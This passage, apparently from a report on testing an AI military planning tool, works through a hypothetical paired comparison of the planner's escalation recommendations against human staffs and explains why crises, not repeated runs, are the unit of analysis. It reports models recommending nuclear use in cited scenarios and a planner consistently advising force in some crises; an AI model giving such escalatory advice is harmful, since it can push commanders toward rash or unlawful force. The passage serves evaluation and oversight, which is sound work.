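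A lower temperature has a different weakness. It makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which removes rare, erratic strikes but makes strikes more common if the most likely answer is itself a strike. A consistent model can also be prone to escalation. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

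### A paired test with 200 answers

A ministry could make the missing comparison. Suppose it gives the planner and 20 human staffs the same ten crises, each with a choice between a restrained option and a more forceful one. The planner answers each crisis 20 times, and each staff answers each crisis once. The planner recommends the forceful option in 40 of its 200 answers (20 per cent), and the staffs recommend it in 24 of their 200 (12 per cent).

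The gap is 8 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, its standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 3.6 points. The 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) would run from about 1 to 15 points. Because that excludes zero, a critic of the supplier could claim that the planner is significantly more escalatory than human officers.

The answers are not independent, however, as a breakdown by crisis makes clear.

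| Crisis | Planner chose force | Staffs chose force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +40 points |
| B | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +80 points |
| Each of the other eight | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | −5 points |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 24 of 200 | +8 points |

The planner gave the same answer each time the testers repeated a crisis, so its 200 answers provide little more evidence than ten would. If the testers had happened to leave out crisis B, the planner and the staffs would each have given 20 forceful answers.

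A sounder method treats each crisis as one observation. The ten gaps average 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 29. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 9.2 points, and for so few observations the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval now runs from about −13 to 29 points. It is only rough, because the formula does not work well with ten such lopsided numbers. Still, it shows that the test does not establish whether the planner is generally more or less forceful than the staffs.

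Running the same ten crises a thousand times each would barely narrow the interval. If other crises vary as much as these do, the testers would need about 65 crises to get back to a margin of 7 points either way. Jensen and colleagues also treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, and their 76 escalation scenarios were about the right number. Repeating each crisis a few times is still useful because it reveals unstable advice, but after that the money should go on new crises.

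Staff time will cost more than computer time. A hawkish staff is likely to be hawkish in every crisis, so one staff's answers are not independent. The ministry therefore needs many staffs as well as many crises. Twenty staffs could share 65 crises, with each staff taking about ten and each crisis going to three staffs. The interval would be somewhat wider than with 20 answers per crisis, but the exercise would need no more staff time than the original one.

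### What a reviewer could do with the result

An interval from −13 to 29 does not rule out that the planner leans towards escalation. If the ministry had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to 10 points, the test would not have shown that the planner stays within that limit, and the reviewer should ask for tests on more crises before drawing a general conclusion.

The 20 runs of crisis B are nevertheless good evidence of how the planner handles that crisis. It recommended force every time, while four in five staffs did not. Lawyers should examine that recommendation first. If using force would be unlawful, the legal finding should include the defect, regardless of the average gap. A recommendation that is lawful but rash is a matter for commanders and ministers.

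The reviewer can also look for a cause. Suppose crises A and B are the only two with a deadline. Payne's results make the deadline a plausible cause, but two cases are too few to confirm it. The testers could write 30 new pairs of crises that differ only in whether there is a deadline, and compare the planner's answers within each pair. If the deadline is the cause, the approval could forbid the staff from entering a deadline unless it is real, or require them to rerun the request without it and show the commander both rankings.

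Another condition could address unstable advice by having the planner run each request five times and report that, say, three runs ranked the air campaign first and two the blockade. This would stop a commander from mistaking one run for a settled judgement, although a commander who wanted an air campaign could cite the three runs that favoured it. The approval could also require every list to include at least one option without force. The engineers should then repeat the paired test with the final instructions in place, including the crises in which the officers agreed that force was necessary.

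All this measures only the planner's advice, not how that advice affects staffs' choices. To measure the effect, the ministry could add a third group of staffs who read the planner's recommendations before choosing, and check how far their choices move towards the planner's in crises like B.
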